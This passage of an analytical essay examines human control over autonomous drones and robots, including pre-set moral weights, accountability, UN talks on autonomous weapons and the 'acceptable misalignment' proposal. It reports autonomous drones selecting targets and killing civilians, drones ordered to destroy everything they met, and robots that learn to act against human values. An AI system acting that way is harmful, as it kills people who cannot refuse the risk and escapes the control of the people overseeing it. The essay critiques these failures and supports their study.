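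Half of Pandeva's 40 participants saw how each fact had affected the score for the decision they were facing, and the other half saw a general rule about how the robot allocates decisions. Pandeva found no significant difference between the groups in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. Negrilă (2024), in *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, also with 40 participants, compared explanations that were always visible with explanations people had to request, and found no significant difference either.

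The type of explanation may still matter despite these results. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Both groups in each study also had access to explanations, so the comparisons can't show whether having an explanation helps. And a person can trust the robot and like its explanations but still leave it the wrong decisions.

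One of Pandeva's general rules is true but fails as an explanation. The robot hands a rescue decision to the person because the decision's sensitivity is above the threshold, and adds that this happens in 30.77% of cases with a large distance and a high temperature. The person learns that the robot usually keeps such decisions, but not why it handed this one over. The figure is also a share of the possible combinations of inputs, so it doesn't show how often the situation occurs in real fires.

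A more serious weakness of the sorting is that the robot can hand over a decision for moral reasons only if it detects the facts that make the decision a moral one. The blood drone's old map doesn't show the festival, so the drone would never hand the decision about it to a person.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), examines several ways of dividing moral decisions between people and software. According to Pandeva's summary, people had meaningful control when they could directly observe the consequences of their decisions, and felt less in control when the consequences came later. This is a concern for weapons designed to have people make the moral decisions long before an attack.

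### Omand's change of mind

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes this kind of advance control in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026. A commission on drones that he chaired in 2014 was much more sceptical. It concluded that nobody could program lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions using the machine learning of the time, because the weapons would have to tell civilians from combatants and judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate.

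Omand now thinks that engineers should be able to train an AI system to act within moral constraints, though he doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent. He argues that commanders already weigh military effect against civilian harm, and confidence in a target against the disadvantages of waiting. They could set those weights in advance, and the machine would apply them.

Omand's case for keeping people on the loop rests on the speed of attacks. A hypersonic missile may arrive seconds after radar detects it, and a swarm of drones can attack faster than anyone can follow. People would set the rules and boundaries beforehand and then supervise, and the commander who set the weights would be accountable for the result. Omand argues that logged weights would make a decision easier to examine than one a soldier made in three seconds under fire.

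The argument is most convincing at sea, where a warship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a swarm and there may be no civilians nearby. But the 2014 conclusion was about ground operations, and Omand says that a declared minefield at sea raises easier questions than a crowded city. The warship example therefore doesn't show that the commission's doubts are out of date. Omand also expects AI to make fewer errors than people, but he cites no trial that measured those errors.

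Monitoring adds little when everything happens so fast. A supervisor who has no time to approve an attack will rarely have time to stop one, so most of the human control lies in the settings. Suppose a commander lets a drone attack whenever

military value − w × expected civilian deaths > 0

For a bridge with a military value of 10 and a w of 5, the drone attacks if its estimate of civilian deaths is below two. The log would record the 5, and a court could ask the commander to defend it, which supports Omand's point about accountability. The log would also record the drone's estimate of one death, but not that six people were sheltering under the bridge. The value of 10 may also have been right in the morning but far too high by the afternoon, if the enemy had retreated and no longer needed the bridge.

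### Proportion, blame and dignity

The bridge example shows why critics doubt that machines can judge proportionality. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it hard to follow the rules that protect civilians. The ethical governor for armed drones handled proportionality with a table of permitted damage, but a person still had to decide how important each target was.

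People misjudge proportionality too, especially when frightened or exhausted. If a drone killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same conditions, banning it could cost lives. Evidence could settle part of this serious argument, but a test in one town would reveal little about another where fighters dress differently or civilians shelter in different buildings.

A lower error rate wouldn't settle who is to blame for the remaining errors. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the risks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for choices the weapon made independently, and pointless to punish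 the weapon.

Omand would blame the commander, which is reasonable if the commander could foresee the results of the settings. But as Anews points out, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. That commander lacks the information that Steen and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility. A law could still hold the commander liable, and the threat of punishment might make commanders more careful. Such a law would assign blame in advance, whether or not the commander could have prevented the deaths.

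The argument from dignity applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines without morality or mortality should not have power over life and death. The ICRC likewise urges states to ensure that such decisions "are never handed over to machines", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On this view, letting a machine kill even a legitimate target wrongs him if no person has considered whether he in particular should die.

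One reply to the dignity argument is that artillery crews also kill people they have never seen, and a soldier firing in panic hardly considers his target's dignity. A defender of the argument can accept this and conclude that some older weapons are wrong too. States already restrict mines, which also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

Dignity gives little reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, since missiles carry no people. This may be why the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, but only restrict the rest.

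### Two drones that picked their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, the youngest a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe it was choosing its own target at the time. Andrew Kramer reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). The headline is stronger than the details in the article support.

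According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises the New York Times report, operators had directed the drone to that petrol station. The software selected a target only in the last part of the flight, and engineers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks, because it failed to get around a nearby building.

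If this account is right, people made the most important moral decision when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The software then made a choice that nobody could review, and a navigation error may have determined who died. Better moral weights for choosing between targets would not have prevented that error. A person in the loop for the last few seconds might have changed where the drone exploded, but that person could have wanted to hit the tanks.

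The evidence of autonomy is still thin. Investigators inferred it partly from the computing modules and lack of remote-control antennas on Russian drones of this kind. They also reported finding terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object the system could attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but that doesn't establish what the software did on 6 July. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays the same New York Times report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

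The deaths may not have been the first of their kind, either. Semafor says, more narrowly, that experts believe they are the first Russia has caused without a human in the loop. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that fully autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The operators had reportedly told ten drones to destroy everything they encountered.

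Engineers in Sweden gave a drone similar freedom in a demonstration with far tighter limits. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the test, which used software from the startup Scaleout Systems and a munition from BAE Systems Bofors. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the best target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

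*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone that relied on a map drawn by people. A pilot stood by to take over, and people had also set the mission's limits. A boundary like this gives commanders real control, because they can rule out a village before the flight, but it works only if they know who is inside the boundary. They know this on a test range, but a field that was empty when they drew the boundary in the morning may have farmers in it by noon.

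The standby pilot offers less protection than it seems. The drone completed its mission without needing communication, which Scaleout presents as an advantage against jamming. But if an enemy jams the link, the drone can continue its attack and the pilot can't stop it. The published account relies heavily on the company's own video, so it is better evidence that the drone can select a target than of how often it selects the wrong one.

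### Two more years of talks

International humanitarian law already applies to drones. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules, and whether those rules should be binding. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

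The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so a majority can't overrule Russia or the United States. A group of government experts had already settled on elements of a possible agreement. According to Tom's Hardware, the group concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules.

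A week of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a decision to work on an international instrument for two more years. The text avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons international law can prohibit outright and which it should regulate. Governments will decide later whether the result is a treaty and how far it binds them.

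Thoni called the major military powers' agreement to take part a big step. Campaigners called the mandate watered down and said more than 95 states had supported a treaty. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thinks a treaty is unlikely by the end of 2028, according to The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*.

Omand saw no realistic prospect of a treaty banning these weapons, and the outcome partly supports his view. That doesn't mean every army should build them. Even without a treaty, a government could allow its ships to shoot down missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on people.

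### How much misalignment is acceptable?

A weapons treaty would not cover rescue robots or delivery drones. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that designers can't fully align autonomous robots with human values and should plan for the failures that remain. They are mainly concerned with robots that keep learning new skills in use, since nobody can know when designing them what they will learn.

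One way to align a robot is to build a machine that is itself a moral agent. That might require something like artificial consciousness, and a machine that truly chose its own values might not choose ours.

The other approach is to give the robot a set of values. This raises the same problems as a drone's reward, such as who may choose the values and how to keep the robot up to date as they change. A short list also leaves a lot to interpretation, a long one may contradict itself, and software may not capture every exception. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that robots will continue to act against our values occasionally, and that even a closely aligned robot could learn to do something unacceptable.

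That conclusion is a weaker objection to alignment than it first appears, because few engineers expect perfection, and a drone that avoids most crowds is better than one that avoids none. A stronger objection is that a high average doesn't show that the remaining failures are tolerable. If a drone crashes into a school on one flight, its record is unacceptable even if it chose well on the previous 999.

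Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and compare it to the risk in a playground. Designers can't prevent every fall, but they can limit the harm by keeping the climbing frame low and the ground soft. The risk must also be justified, which depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Finally, people must be able to revise their judgement when conditions change. For example, some playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers.

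Omand would put moral weights into the machine, whereas van Lier and colleagues want to place less of the moral burden on it. They point out that people can live with animals that don't share human values because people can roughly anticipate what an animal can and can't do. They propose first testing a robot's abilities and making its appearance match them, for example by removing eyes that can't see. Designers would next match the robot to a suitable place and role. People would then evaluate what it learns, first in public settings and later in private homes, and would change or stop the trial if they couldn't keep the risk within limits.

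The proposal doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is too much. It requires reducing risk "as far as reasonably possible", but a drone company and the people its drones fly over may disagree about what is reasonable. The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't fully specify how to make that judgement.

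Still, the blood drone's planners can use the three conditions. A parachute and a larger battery reserve would limit the harm. To justify the risk that remained, the hospital and the drone company would need to involve residents under the route and compensate anyone the drone injured. The city could revise its approval after a near miss or close the river route during a festival.

These conditions are much harder to meet for an armed drone over a city, because death is irreversible and the people below cannot refuse the risk. Automatic defence of a warship against missiles comes closer to meeting them, provided the crew can keep civilian boats and aircraft out of range.

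On the blood flight, people can make most of these moral decisions before take-off, when there is time to consult those who would bear the risk. If something turns up that they didn't plan for, such as a crowd on the bank, the operator still needs to decide what to do.
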